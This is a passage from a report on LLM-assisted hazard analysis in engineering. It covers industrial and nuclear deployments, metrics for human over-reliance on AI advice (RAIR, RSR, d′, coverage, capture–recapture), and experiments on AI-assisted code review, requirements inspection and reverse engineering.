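The examples for vehicles come mainly from the tools' developers. Fraunhofer IESE's *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* presents LASAR, a tool that uses LLMs to help safety engineers with the car industry's version of this procedure, but it is not evidence that carmakers use the tool. A sister institute, Fraunhofer IKS, tried its own hazard-analysis tools on a small manufacturing case in which people and machines work together. The tools needed less expert effort than traditional workshops but found a less complete set of hazards than experts did without them. A company that adopted them only to save time could miss hazards that its experts would have found.

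Bosch and colleagues interviewed a development lead at an aviation company that makes crew-planning software, where AI now generates 22% of the production code. The company uses AI regularly, but for writing software rather than finding hazards in an aircraft.

### Nuclear licensing

Nuclear power has the most public examples, and most of them concern paperwork. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy announced a demonstration with two national laboratories, Microsoft and the start-up Everstar (*Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines*, 2026). The team used AI to convert an existing safety analysis into part of a licence application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the tool produced a 208-page chapter in about a day, work that typically takes a team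 four to six weeks.

The comparison leaves out the time that experts would need to correct the chapter. One expert reviewer found the chapter consistent with a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. Everstar (2026) gives a more favorable account, reporting that reviewers praised the output's "quality, rigor, and depth". The tool started from a finished safety analysis, so the demonstration shows that AI can quickly rewrite such an analysis for a different regulator, but not whether AI would have found the hazards in it.

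Everstar also claims that reactor developers, national laboratories and large utilities already use its products. It gives no figures on how these organizations use them or whether their analyses improved. The NRC is moving more slowly. Its chief data officer told FedScoop that most of the agency's own AI uses were still pilots (*NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026).

Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, said in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that he uses AI every day and that it helps his team draft regulatory and safety documents. He estimated that it gets them "between 70 and 90% of the way there" and stressed that the expert remains responsible. The remaining 10 to 30% could involve only wording or include the most important hazard.

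### Flags that change a design

The same article contains the strongest hint of AI affecting a design. On a tour of the Natrium reactor project in Wyoming in October 2026, Bill Gates, who founded the company behind it, said, "We’re using AI itself to check our plans, check our designs." He was describing a specific task on a real project, but he gave no example of a problem the AI had found and did not say whether the engineers had changed anything because of it.

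It is unknown how often advisory tools change what engineers build. None of these surveys, interviews or deployments measured how many design changes began with a tool's flag, and the research literature does not provide this figure either. Many of the 90 papers that Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed test whether an LLM can do a safety task at all when given a suitable prompt, rather than whether engineers adopt it.

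Companies could start to collect this information with little extra work. A HAZOP team already records each problem and the person who must deal with it, so it would only need to add a column for whether a person or the tool raised the problem first. Someone would then have to trace each entry to the revised drawing and record the flags that engineers rejected. Without the rejected flags, nobody could distinguish a tool with three useful flags out of thirty from one with three out of three thousand.

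## How reliance and its effect on the analysis are measured

A company that kept records of rejected flags might find that its engineers accepted 83% of the correct flags. Its analyses could still have become worse, because this figure leaves out any hazards that the engineers used to find themselves and now miss. Researchers have better measures, but they developed most of them for people answering single questions with known answers, about hotel reviews, used cars and skin lesions rather than hazards in a design.

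### Measures for single answers

Suppose an engineer answers 25 yes-or-no questions about the household hot-water tank, such as whether a late command to the heater could overheat the water. She then sees the tool's answers and may change her own. Her first answers match the tool's on 15 questions and differ on 10. Of those 10, the tool is right on six and she is right on four. She switches to the tool's answer on three of the six it got right and two of the four it got wrong.

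| Measure | Formula | The engineer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the tool ÷ all answers | 20/25 = 80% |
| Switch fraction | Answers changed to match the tool ÷ first answers that differed from it | 5/10 = 50% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Wrong first answers corrected after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by correct advice | 3/6 = 50% |
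| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Correct first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers followed by wrong advice | 2/4 = 50% |

The agreement rate is easy to collect, but 15 of her 20 matches with the tool are answers she gave before seeing its answers. The rate also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that is right on seven out of ten decisions. A person who follows it on seven of the ten can make between four and ten correct decisions, depending on which seven they follow.

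The switch fraction leaves out answers that matched the AI tool's advice from the start, but it counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is |final − first| ÷ |advice − first|. If an engineer first puts the chance of a jammed relief valve at 2% a year, the tool suggests 10% and she settles on 4%, the weight is 2/8, or 0.25. (The appendix of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) inverts this formula, which would give 4.) The weight of advice does not show whether 10% was a better estimate than 2%. Averages are ambiguous, since an engineer who moves a quarter of the way to the tool's estimate every time has the same average as one who fully adopts every fourth suggestion and ignores the rest.

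RAIR and RSR, which come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), take correctness into account and should be read together. The engineer in the example scores 50% on both, so she gave way half the time whether the tool was right or wrong, no better than tossing a coin. Yet her score on the ten disputed questions rose from four to five, because the tool was right more often than she was. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that accuracy can improve only because people follow more advice, without getting any better at judging it.

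RAIR and RSR can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR, so measuring RAIR alone would have made them look like an improvement.

Studies also use different denominators to calculate "over-reliance", so their rates are not always comparable. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 studies, divide the number of correct answers that people gave up by the number of all initial disagreements with the advice. This gives the engineer an over-reliance rate of 2/10, or 20%. Schemmer and colleagues count only the disagreements in which the advice was wrong, which gives a rate of 2/4, or 50%.

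RAIR and RSR exclude every case in which the person and the tool agree from the start, including those where both are wrong. These shared errors matter a lot in hazard analysis, because when the person and the tool agree, nobody has a reason to look again. The two rates also exclude answers that neither side proposed at first. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), teams of experienced trivia players answered before they saw suggestions from two AI systems. The teams reached a correct answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither they nor the AI had initially been right, and neither rate would count these successes.

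Finally, both rates can be calculated only if people give an answer before they see the AI's advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people in many real jobs never do this, and that those who do may be reluctant to change their first answer.

### Telling good advice from bad

An engineer who accepts most correct flags may be good at recognising them, or may simply accept most flags. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to cases where a person initially disagrees with an AI. The hit rate H is the share of correct advice that the person then follows, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice that the person follows. From these they calculate two numbers:

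- **Sensitivity:** d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- **Criterion:** c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice. The value of c is positive if the person generally tends to reject advice and negative if they tend to accept it. With yes-or-no answers, H is the same as RAIR, and F is 1 − RSR. The engineer with the 25 questions has H = F = 50%, so her d′ and c are both zero.

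This calculation changes the interpretation of an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, participants switched from a wrong answer after correct advice 30% of the time, and from a correct answer after wrong advice almost as often, 28% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the 72% of correct answers that participants kept as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But calculated from these averages, d′ is only about 0.04 and c is 0.56, which means that participants mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong.

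A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Its rates were 39% and 69%, giving a d′ of about 0.23 and a c of 0.40. This group was more willing to take advice and perhaps slightly better at judging it, though only the rise in RAIR was statistically significant, and only barely.

Berger and colleagues found a similar reluctance in ten datasets, several of them from doctors, with more than 41,000 decisions in total. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of 0.6.

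A negative c is not automatically a fault. Berger and colleagues show that people should lean towards accepting advice when the AI is more accurate than they are. Since a missed hazard usually does more harm than a false flag, a sensible analyst will also accept some flags she considers doubtful. A low d′ is more worrying, because no change in willingness to accept advice can fully make up for it.

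### Richer advice about used cars

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) show in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* why the distinction matters when designing an advisory tool. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. An LLM gave them advice based on both the photographs and the technical data, which makes the advice "multi-modal". Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the LLM's advice was right for exactly 75% of them.

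One group saw only the overall verdict. Other groups also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the data alone, written explanations, or both.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| c | −0.31 | −0.56 |

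(The last two rows are calculated from the first two.) The group with the richest display made more correct decisions, but most of the change was in c. They accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, and their score rose because most of the advice was correct; accepting all of it would have given them 75%.

Mishra and colleagues found that showing people the separate verdicts from the photographs and the data made a difference only when the two agreed. People then followed correct advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% instead of 37.5%). The researchers had expected people to become more careful when the verdicts differed. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched, so agreement was no evidence of correctness in this experiment. The result for wrong advice comes from only eight listings, so its exact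 size is uncertain.

The same mistake could happen in hazard analysis. If a tool shows that its FMEA and STPA modules both flagged a relief valve, an engineer might take this as two independent confirmations even though the same LLM produced both.

The d′ values in this experiment are not comparable with those from Berger and colleagues. Participants saw the advice before giving any answer, so "following" it includes cases where they would have given the same answer without it. A participant who ignored the advice and judged 56% of the cars correctly would also get a d′ of 0.31. The difference between the groups is still informative because Mishra and colleagues assigned participants to them at random.

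### Why a list of hazards needs other measures

A hazard analysis has no fixed number of items. The analyst writes as many entries as she thinks necessary, and the tool can generate any number of suggestions. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that agreement rates and switch fractions do not work for open-ended text like this.

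Acceptance is hard to count when an engineer keeps only part of an AI tool's output. For example, an LLM's flag might read "The relief valve can jam because of frost; check it monthly," and an engineer could keep the jammed valve, replace frost with limescale and delete the monthly check. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest recording acceptance separately for each component of an output, which in a HAZOP table would be the hazard, its cause, its consequence and the safeguard. Researchers also have to decide beforehand when two entries describe the same hazard. Otherwise, an analyst can improve her score by splitting one hazard into three.

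Researchers can calculate the signal-detection measure d′ for how an analyst judges the tool's flags, but not for her own search for hazards. The calculation requires a false-alarm rate, which in turn requires a count of the opportunities for a false alarm. The tool's wrong flags provide that count, but nobody can count all the non-hazards that an analyst might have written down in her own search and didn't.

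These measures leave out the analyst's own search for hazards. They begin when the tool gives advice, and the tool gives no advice about a hazard it missed. Gor and colleagues come closer in their trivia tournament by separating the decision whether to adopt a suggestion after reading it from the decision whether to let an AI teammate answer alone. An analyst who skips the cold-water inlet because the tool has "done" it is making the second kind of decision, which a record of accepted and rejected flags would not include.

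Analysts can rationally search somewhat less when they use a good tool, because the absence of a flag is some evidence that there is no hazard. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person working with an alarm system should use a lenient criterion when the system gives an alert and a stricter one when it is silent. Reduced searching becomes a problem when an analyst treats the silence as stronger evidence than the tool's record justifies, or stops looking at all.

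Three measures cover what acceptance rates leave out:

- **Coverage** is the number of hazards on the reference list that the analysis contains, divided by the number on the list.
- **Precision** is the number of valid entries in the analysis divided by all its entries.
- **Independent discovery** is the number of hazards that the analyst found although the tool did not flag them, divided by all the hazards that it did not flag.

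### Twenty hazards

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge from acceptance. A design has 20 hazards, all known to the evaluator. The tool flags 12 of them and adds 3 false ones. Working alone, the analyst finds 13 hazards, including 8 of the 12 the tool flags and 5 of the 8 it misses. Working with the tool, she accepts 10 of its 12 correct flags and 2 of its 3 false ones, but finds only 2 of the 8 hazards it misses. For simplicity, the example assumes she adds no false hazards of her own.

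| | Analyst alone | Analyst with the tool | Both lists, made separately and pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 12 hazards the tool flags | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Of the 8 hazards it does not flag | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| **Coverage** | 13/20 = 65% | 12/20 = 60% | 17/20 = 85% |
| False entries | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| **Precision** | 13/13 = 100% | 12/14 = 86% | 17/20 = 85% |
| **Independent discovery** | 5/8 = 63% | 2/8 = 25% | 5/8 = 63% |

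The analyst accepts 83% of the tool's correct flags, but her analysis gets worse because she gains a net two hazards among those the tool flags and loses three among those it doesn't. She ends up covering 60% of the hazards, the same share as the tool's list alone.

The 83% is also less impressive than it looks because she would have found 8 of those 12 hazards alone. Two to four of the ten flags she accepted were new to her. The exact number depends on how many of the hazards she rejected she would otherwise have found, and nobody could know that without a record of what she thought before seeing the tool's list.

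The pooled column shows what the two lists contain together if neither influences the other. It includes the three false flags and assumes that nobody removes a correct flag while merging the lists, which is optimistic. How well this arrangement performs with real people depends on the order of work. Still, the difference between 85% and 60% is much larger than the difference between the analyst's two attempts. A researcher who only compared her work with and without the tool would conclude that the tool was slightly harmful and miss that its list contained four hazards she needed.

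Her d′ for the flags is 0.54, but this number is nearly worthless because there were only three false flags. If she had rejected one more of them, it would have been 1.40. If she had rejected all three, the formula would have failed, because z(0) is minus infinity. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), which measured how well people distinguish images of hazardous and safe scenes, uses the standard correction of replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. That would give the analyst a d′ of 1.93, but the estimate would still depend on only three false flags.

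Coverage also has a weakness, because it counts every hazard equally. If one of the three hazards she lost could kill someone and the two she gained concern minor leaks, a fall of five percentage points understates how much worse her analysis became. Researchers can report coverage separately for the most severe hazards, provided that experts rate severity before they see anyone's analysis.

### Planting hazards and withholding flags

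Real designs do not come with a complete list of their hazards, so researchers can plant some and count how many each analyst finds. For example, they might alter the drawings of a hot-water tank by removing the check valve from the cold-water pipe or moving the relief pipe's outlet to a place where people stand. The design may also contain hazards that the researchers do not know about.

The result depends on how hard the planted hazards are to find. People can plant only hazards they can think of. These are probably easier to find than the ones that surprise everybody in operation, so coverage will look better than it is. Telling analysts that a drawing contains planted hazards may also make them search harder than they would at work.

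Researchers can plant errors in the tool's output in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend this for comparing how often people rely on an LLM with how often it is correct. Planting errors also solves the problem of having only three false flags. Schemmer and colleagues similarly selected reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong, although it was normally right 86% of the time. But analysts who repeatedly see errors may become more suspicious than they would be with the real tool.

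It is harder to measure the effect on analysts when the tool doesn't flag a hazard. Comparing the hazards it flags with those it misses doesn't isolate this effect, because the tool may miss the ones that are difficult for everybody. Withholding correct flags at random avoids this problem. Suppose the tool flags limescale in the relief valve. Some analysts work without the tool, some see its full list, and some see the list without the limescale flag. Other analysts' lists omit different flags, so the result doesn't depend on a single hazard.

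If 60% of the analysts without the tool find the limescale and only 30% of those with the shortened list do, the incomplete list has halved the chance of discovery. If 80% of those with the full list record it, flagging it has raised the rate by 20 percentage points. A tool with these figures would help analysts catch the hazards it flags but make them more likely to overlook the ones it misses, so its overall effect would depend on how many it misses. Because the hazard is the same in every group, such a trial can separate omission errors from ordinary oversights.

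Such a trial needs many analysts, since each contributes only a few withheld flags. It should also use a design that nobody is about to build. If a company runs the trial on a live project, somebody has to restore the withheld flags before the analysis is signed off.

### Estimating what nobody found

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of hazards without a complete reference list. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a population. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two separate lists of hazards can serve as the two catches.

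In the example, the analyst alone finds 13 hazards, the tool finds 12, and 8 are on both lists. The tool has therefore found 8/13, or 62%, of the analyst's hazards. If it finds about the same share of all hazards, then its 12 are about 62% of the total:

Estimated total = 13 × 12 / 8 = 19.5

The true number is 20, so the estimate is very close. The two lists together contain 17 hazards, so a team that did not know the true number would learn from the estimate that two or three were probably still missing.

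It works so well here because the example makes the two lists almost independent. The analyst finds about two-thirds of the hazards the tool flags and nearly the same share of those it doesn't. Real analysts and tools are likely to share blind spots. An LLM is trained on many of the same textbooks and published examples that the analyst has read, and both may work from the same description of the system.

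Suppose this description leaves out the people who maintain the equipment, and ten more hazards involve them. The design then has 30 hazards, but neither list changes, so the overlap is still 8 and the estimate is still 19.5. The estimate is also too low in less extreme cases, where some hazards are easy for both to find and others are hard for both. This makes the overlap larger than chance would produce, which lowers the estimate because the overlap is the divisor.

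Some evidence from other fields suggests that people and AI struggle with the same cases. In data from Berger and colleagues, when one person correctly disagreed with the AI, a second person who had not seen its answer gave the same wrong answer as the AI 53% of the time.

The method badly underestimates the number of hazards if the analyst has already seen the tool's flags. With the tool, she records 12 hazards, 10 of which are also on its list of 12, so the estimate is 12 × 12 / 10 = 14.4. The two lists together contain 14, so a team would conclude that it had found practically every hazard, when it had missed six of the 20.

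False flags cause the opposite error. If nobody removes the tool's three false flags, the estimate becomes 13 × 15 / 8, or about 24. The small numbers also add uncertainty. One match more or fewer between the original lists would change the estimate to 17 or 22. The figure is therefore best treated as a rough minimum, and only after someone has checked the entries. An estimate well above the number already found is a good reason to keep searching, but one close to that number is only weak evidence that the search is complete.

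### Asking people instead

Questionnaires take much less effort than any of these methods. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which also collected ratings of things such as trust, confidence or usefulness. They conclude that these ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about relying on an AI system followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. But people who follow advice more often are not necessarily following the right advice. People who used the underlying evidence more also tended to have lower scores, so a company that aimed for high scores could end up favouring the engineers who check least.

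Trust can also stay the same while behaviour changes. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, although RAIR rose from 30% to 39%. Schoeffer and colleagues note that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. An engineer who distrusts the tool may still copy its list when short of time, and one who trusts it may reject a flag because she knows the valve in question.

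Observing whether people check the tool's output is more useful. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how often users open sources or ask follow-up questions. In hazard analysis, software could record whether the analyst opened a valve's data sheet before accepting the tool's flag about that valve. An analyst who accepts forty flags in two minutes has not verified them, even if all forty are correct.

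Self-reported time savings have a different weakness. An engineer has to estimate how long the job would have taken without the tool, and she may forget to count the hours that she or a colleague spent on checking or preparation, such as the month of modelling before the HAZOP trial on the gas platform.

Even measured time savings can mislead if nobody measures coverage as well. Suppose the analyst in the example needs ten hours alone and six with the tool. She correctly reports saving four hours, and she appears far more productive because her time per hazard falls from 46 minutes to 30, but her analysis contains one hazard fewer. A fairer comparison would give her ten hours in both conditions and let her spend the four she saved looking for the eight hazards that the tool did not flag.

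## Over-reliance: what experiments on AI-assisted technical review found

The hypothetical analyst in the twenty-hazard example found fewer hazards with the tool than without it, because she searched less where it flagged nothing. Real engineers may well do better. Experiments on AI-assisted technical work give some idea of how people behave, although most participants were students or programmers rather than safety engineers.

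### How a suggestion causes an error

Suppose an engineer starts analysing the household hot-water tank after the tool has listed twelve flags under "thermostat", "cut-out" and "relief valve". She will probably use these headings as her starting categories. Psychologists call this anchoring, the strong influence of the first information a person receives. The headings help her think of more ways in which the three parts can fail, but nothing prompts her to consider the householder, who isn't a part and has no heading.

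Next she checks the flags. Each one raises a specific question, such as whether limescale can jam this particular valve, which she can answer in a few minutes with a data sheet. Looking for something that nobody has mentioned is vaguer and may produce nothing, so checking the flags tends to come first and can use up most of a half-day session. If she hurries the checks, she makes commission errors. For example, she may accept the claim "The cut-out resets itself" because it sounds like something an engineer would write, when only the data sheet shows that it is wrong.

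When she reaches the end of the list, the table is full and the tool has not flagged the cold-water inlet. If she takes this to mean that the inlet is safe and so misses a hazard there, she makes an omission error. She has not accepted any bad advice, so there is no particular moment for her to regret.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that a tool can mislead people when it gives no output. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a study with clinicians in which the AI withheld some of its predictions. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, which in medicine are usually missed diagnoses. The parallel with technical review is loose, because withholding a prediction is different from finding nothing to flag.

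### The nearest studies of hazard analysts

A literature search found no controlled experiment comparing hazard analysts' work with and without an AI tool, though one may exist. The closest studies measured other things. In the water-heater trial by Diemert and Weber, two STPA analysts graded ChatGPT's answers, so the trial tested ChatGPT, not the analysts. Qi and colleagues used a case study to compare three ways for an expert team to share an STPA with ChatGPT. *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment* reports that engineers benefited from an AI tool's reasons and proposed ratings during a HARA. This was also a case study, so it cannot show what the engineers would have done without the tool.

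In *Knowledge graph enhanced retrieval-augmented generation for failure mode and effects analysis* (2024), ten participants, some of them FMEA experts, looked up information in an existing FMEA with a chatbot and with a spreadsheet. They did not have to find any new failures. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a more relevant design, in which participants judge whether security threats are realistic, some with an LLM and some without. It is a registered report, a plan published before the main results, and covers only a pilot.

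*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), which compared methods of safety analysis before LLMs existed, shows that such trials are feasible. Participants in its pilot asked for a lecture on safety engineering beforehand and for more than an hour and a half per task, which may explain why researchers prefer quicker tasks. No one has yet run a similar trial with an AI tool, so Siddique's argument that a plausible but incomplete list can lead an engineer to stop searching remains untested on hazard analysts.

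### Professional developers reviewing code

Code review is probably the best stand-in for safety analysis, because a reviewer searches for an unknown number of problems in something another person designed. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues recruited 29 people, all but one of them professional developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 short programs and analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. Most participants contributed two or three reviews, each of a different program and in a different condition. They worked unaided in the first condition, started from a review written by ChatGPT using GPT-4 in the second, and started from a review that listed every planted issue in the third. The researchers presented this last review as automatic.

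| | Unaided | Started from ChatGPT's review | Started from a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines with comments, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

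ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Reviewers who started from them reported a median of 50%, the same as without help. Their reviews were longer, but the additional material was mostly minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers rated the planted issues at 2.2 and ChatGPT's other suggestions at 1.6.

Tufano and colleagues conclude that the supplied review biased the reviewers, who found hardly any planted issues beyond those it listed. This is likely, but the percentages alone do not prove it. If an unaided reviewer finds everything ChatGPT finds plus a little more, its list would add nothing, and the median would be 50% in both conditions even without bias. If people and ChatGPT find issues independently, reviewers who kept all its correct comments and searched as hard as before would have reached about 71%. The real overlap is probably somewhere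 in between, in which case the reviewers did search less thoroughly themselves.

Participants also commented on fewer different lines with ChatGPT's review, 371 between them against 484 without it, and mostly stayed close to the lines it had mentioned. They still kept searching and added nearly five issues of their own on average.

The finding of "no difference" is also imprecise because there were so few reviews. The 95% interval for the effect of ChatGPT's review, calculated from the paper's regression, runs from halving the odds of finding a planted issue to doubling them.

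Reviewers did not save a significant amount of time, even with the complete review, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The same seems to be true in industry. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites this experiment as a caution against over-trust, together with an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed code changes). Developers in that study acted on many of the automated comments, but the average pull request took longer to close.

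### Students inspecting requirements

Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, had 34 computer engineering undergraduates inspect the written requirements for two video games, about 40 for each game, in an experiment. Roughly half the requirements contained a "smell", a sign of possible trouble such as a vague pronoun or two numbers that contradict each other. The students could use ChatGPT, with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, in only one of two sessions held a week apart. Half of them had it in the first session and half in the second.

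The students' F1 score for detecting smells was about 8% lower with ChatGPT than without it. The 95% credible intervals for the two scores overlap, so the drop is uncertain, but there was no sign of improvement. The students also saved no time and were no better at judging which smells were harmful.

Broccia and colleagues suggest that students delegated part of the inspection to ChatGPT instead of reading closely, but they did not measure this directly. The F1 score does not separate omission errors from commission errors. It also does not show whether ChatGPT gave the students bad advice or distracted them from their own reading.

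In the same experiment, students who began unaided improved by about 12% between the sessions, while those who began with ChatGPT improved by about 7% (6% in the paper's own summary). Starting with the tool therefore seems to have roughly halved what they learned. If so, giving the tool to new analysts on their first day could slow their training, in addition to any skill that experienced engineers lose over the years.

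The learning result is weaker than it looks. The students who began unaided had ChatGPT in their second session, while the others had it only in their first. Any difference in improvement between the groups therefore mixes the effect of having started with the tool with the effect of having it in the second session. Two groups and two sessions provide only four averages, which are too few to separate these effects without relying on assumptions in the statistical model. All the students also inspected the games in the same order, and the second game may have been easier.

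### Students starting from a draft model

Students in another experiment relied heavily on an LLM and still produced better work. *The impact of LLM-generated models on novice domain modelers* (2026) reports on 127 undergraduates who drew domain models, which are diagrams of the things a piece of software must deal with and how they relate. In a model for software that monitors a hot-water tank, the boxes, called classes, might represent a sensor, a valve and a householder. One group received an LLM's draft that aimed for correct classes, another received one that aimed for completeness, and a third received no draft.

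On average, students kept 85% of the correct classes in the drafts and 67% of the incorrect ones. Treating these as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.7. The students could recognise some wrong classes but mostly accepted what they received. Even so, the drafts led to more complete sets of classes in simple projects and more accurate relationships in both simple and complex projects.

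In hazard analysis, relying on a draft of the control diagram is risky. An incorrect box wastes some of the analyst's time on commands that don't exist. A missing box, such as the householder's, is worse because an STPA covers only what is in the diagram. The percentages above don't count such omissions.

### Reverse engineering and security patches

Reverse-engineering a program means working out what it does without its original source code. For *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues observed 24 novices and 24 experts doing this for 109 hours in total. Each participant worked on two programs that had hidden weaknesses, with LLM features available for only one of them. When using these features, they could choose among models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

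The researchers graded a written explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the minutes taken. With an LLM, the novices' average rate rose by about 98%, from roughly 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, and was then statistically indistinguishable from the experts' rate. The experts' rate did not change significantly. Because this measure combines understanding with speed, nearly doubling the rate does not mean novices understood twice as much.

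With the LLM, the experts were more than twice as fast on four functions that implemented well-known algorithms, but took at least three times as long on two custom functions. An LLM might similarly give a safety engineer quick help with standard relief-valve failures but little help with a plant's unusual features.

Asking the LLM to find vulnerabilities was the least successful use. Participants who did so more often had lower scores, though people who were already stuck may have been more likely to try it. Three participants reported a buffer overflow, a common type of security flaw, that did not exist. The LLM had suggested it to all three. These were clear commission errors, and they occurred even though the participants checked at length, spending more than three times the average time on the functions concerned.

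Twenty of the 96 explanations contained at least one misunderstanding, ten with the LLM and ten without it. One expert admitted to relying too much on the LLM and said that "sometimes it caused me to miss important details". The researchers could count invented flaws more easily than missed details.

Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, expect that people who repair security flaws with an LLM will work faster but produce more "fake fixes", which pass the visible tests and leave the flaw in place. They have published a plan and a pilot with eight PhD students, who used GPT-4o-mini. Contrary to the prediction, none of the 16 repairs made with the LLM were fake fixes, compared with two of the 16 made without it. Eight repairs passed every security test with the LLM, and seven did without it. The pilot is far too small to settle the question, but it suggests that over-reliance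 does not always make the result worse. Some participants trusted the LLM's output with little checking, and the output was apparently good enough that this did no harm.

### When disagreeing takes effort

The largest experiment used a much simpler task. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half the participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, and the other half also had to type in the right number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence that people correct an AI's mistakes less often when correcting them takes extra effort.

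The second group corrected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, but it also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Its accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison, at 68% against 66%, and no different in the fuller statistical model. The extra typing made people more willing to accept suggestions in general without making them worse at judging them. A hazard-analysis tool that requires a written reason for every rejected flag might have the same effect, leading engineers to accept more of its flags, both correct and wrong.

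Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they overlooked fewer errors. Scepticism helped here partly because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. With a tool that is usually right, the same people might lose more accuracy by rejecting good advice than they gain by catching errors.

How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. On the tank, a reviewer would probably notice a flag that gives the wrong temperature, but she is more likely to accept one that is wrong about how the cut-out works.

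### Do experts over-rely less?

Much of the research on automation bias tests people who have little knowledge of the task and nothing at stake. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this explains many of the contradictory results. They sorted the studies in their review as follows:

- Five found automation bias among crowd workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.
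- Two found it among people with relevant expertise who were doing something outside their normal work.
- Three found it among experts on realistic tasks from their own field, but the evidence was much weaker.
- Four found none, and all four had experts doing realistic tasks.

(They give the number of studies that found bias as nine, but their breakdown adds up to ten.)

This objection to applying the student experiments to safety engineers is serious, and other studies support it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public received AI advice on an identification task. The cadets switched to wrong advice at a rate of 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public.

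Expertise does not remove the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but participants replaced a correct initial judgment with wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency between estimates made two weeks apart. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Under time pressure, participants relied on it more, and their errors from following it were larger but not more frequent.

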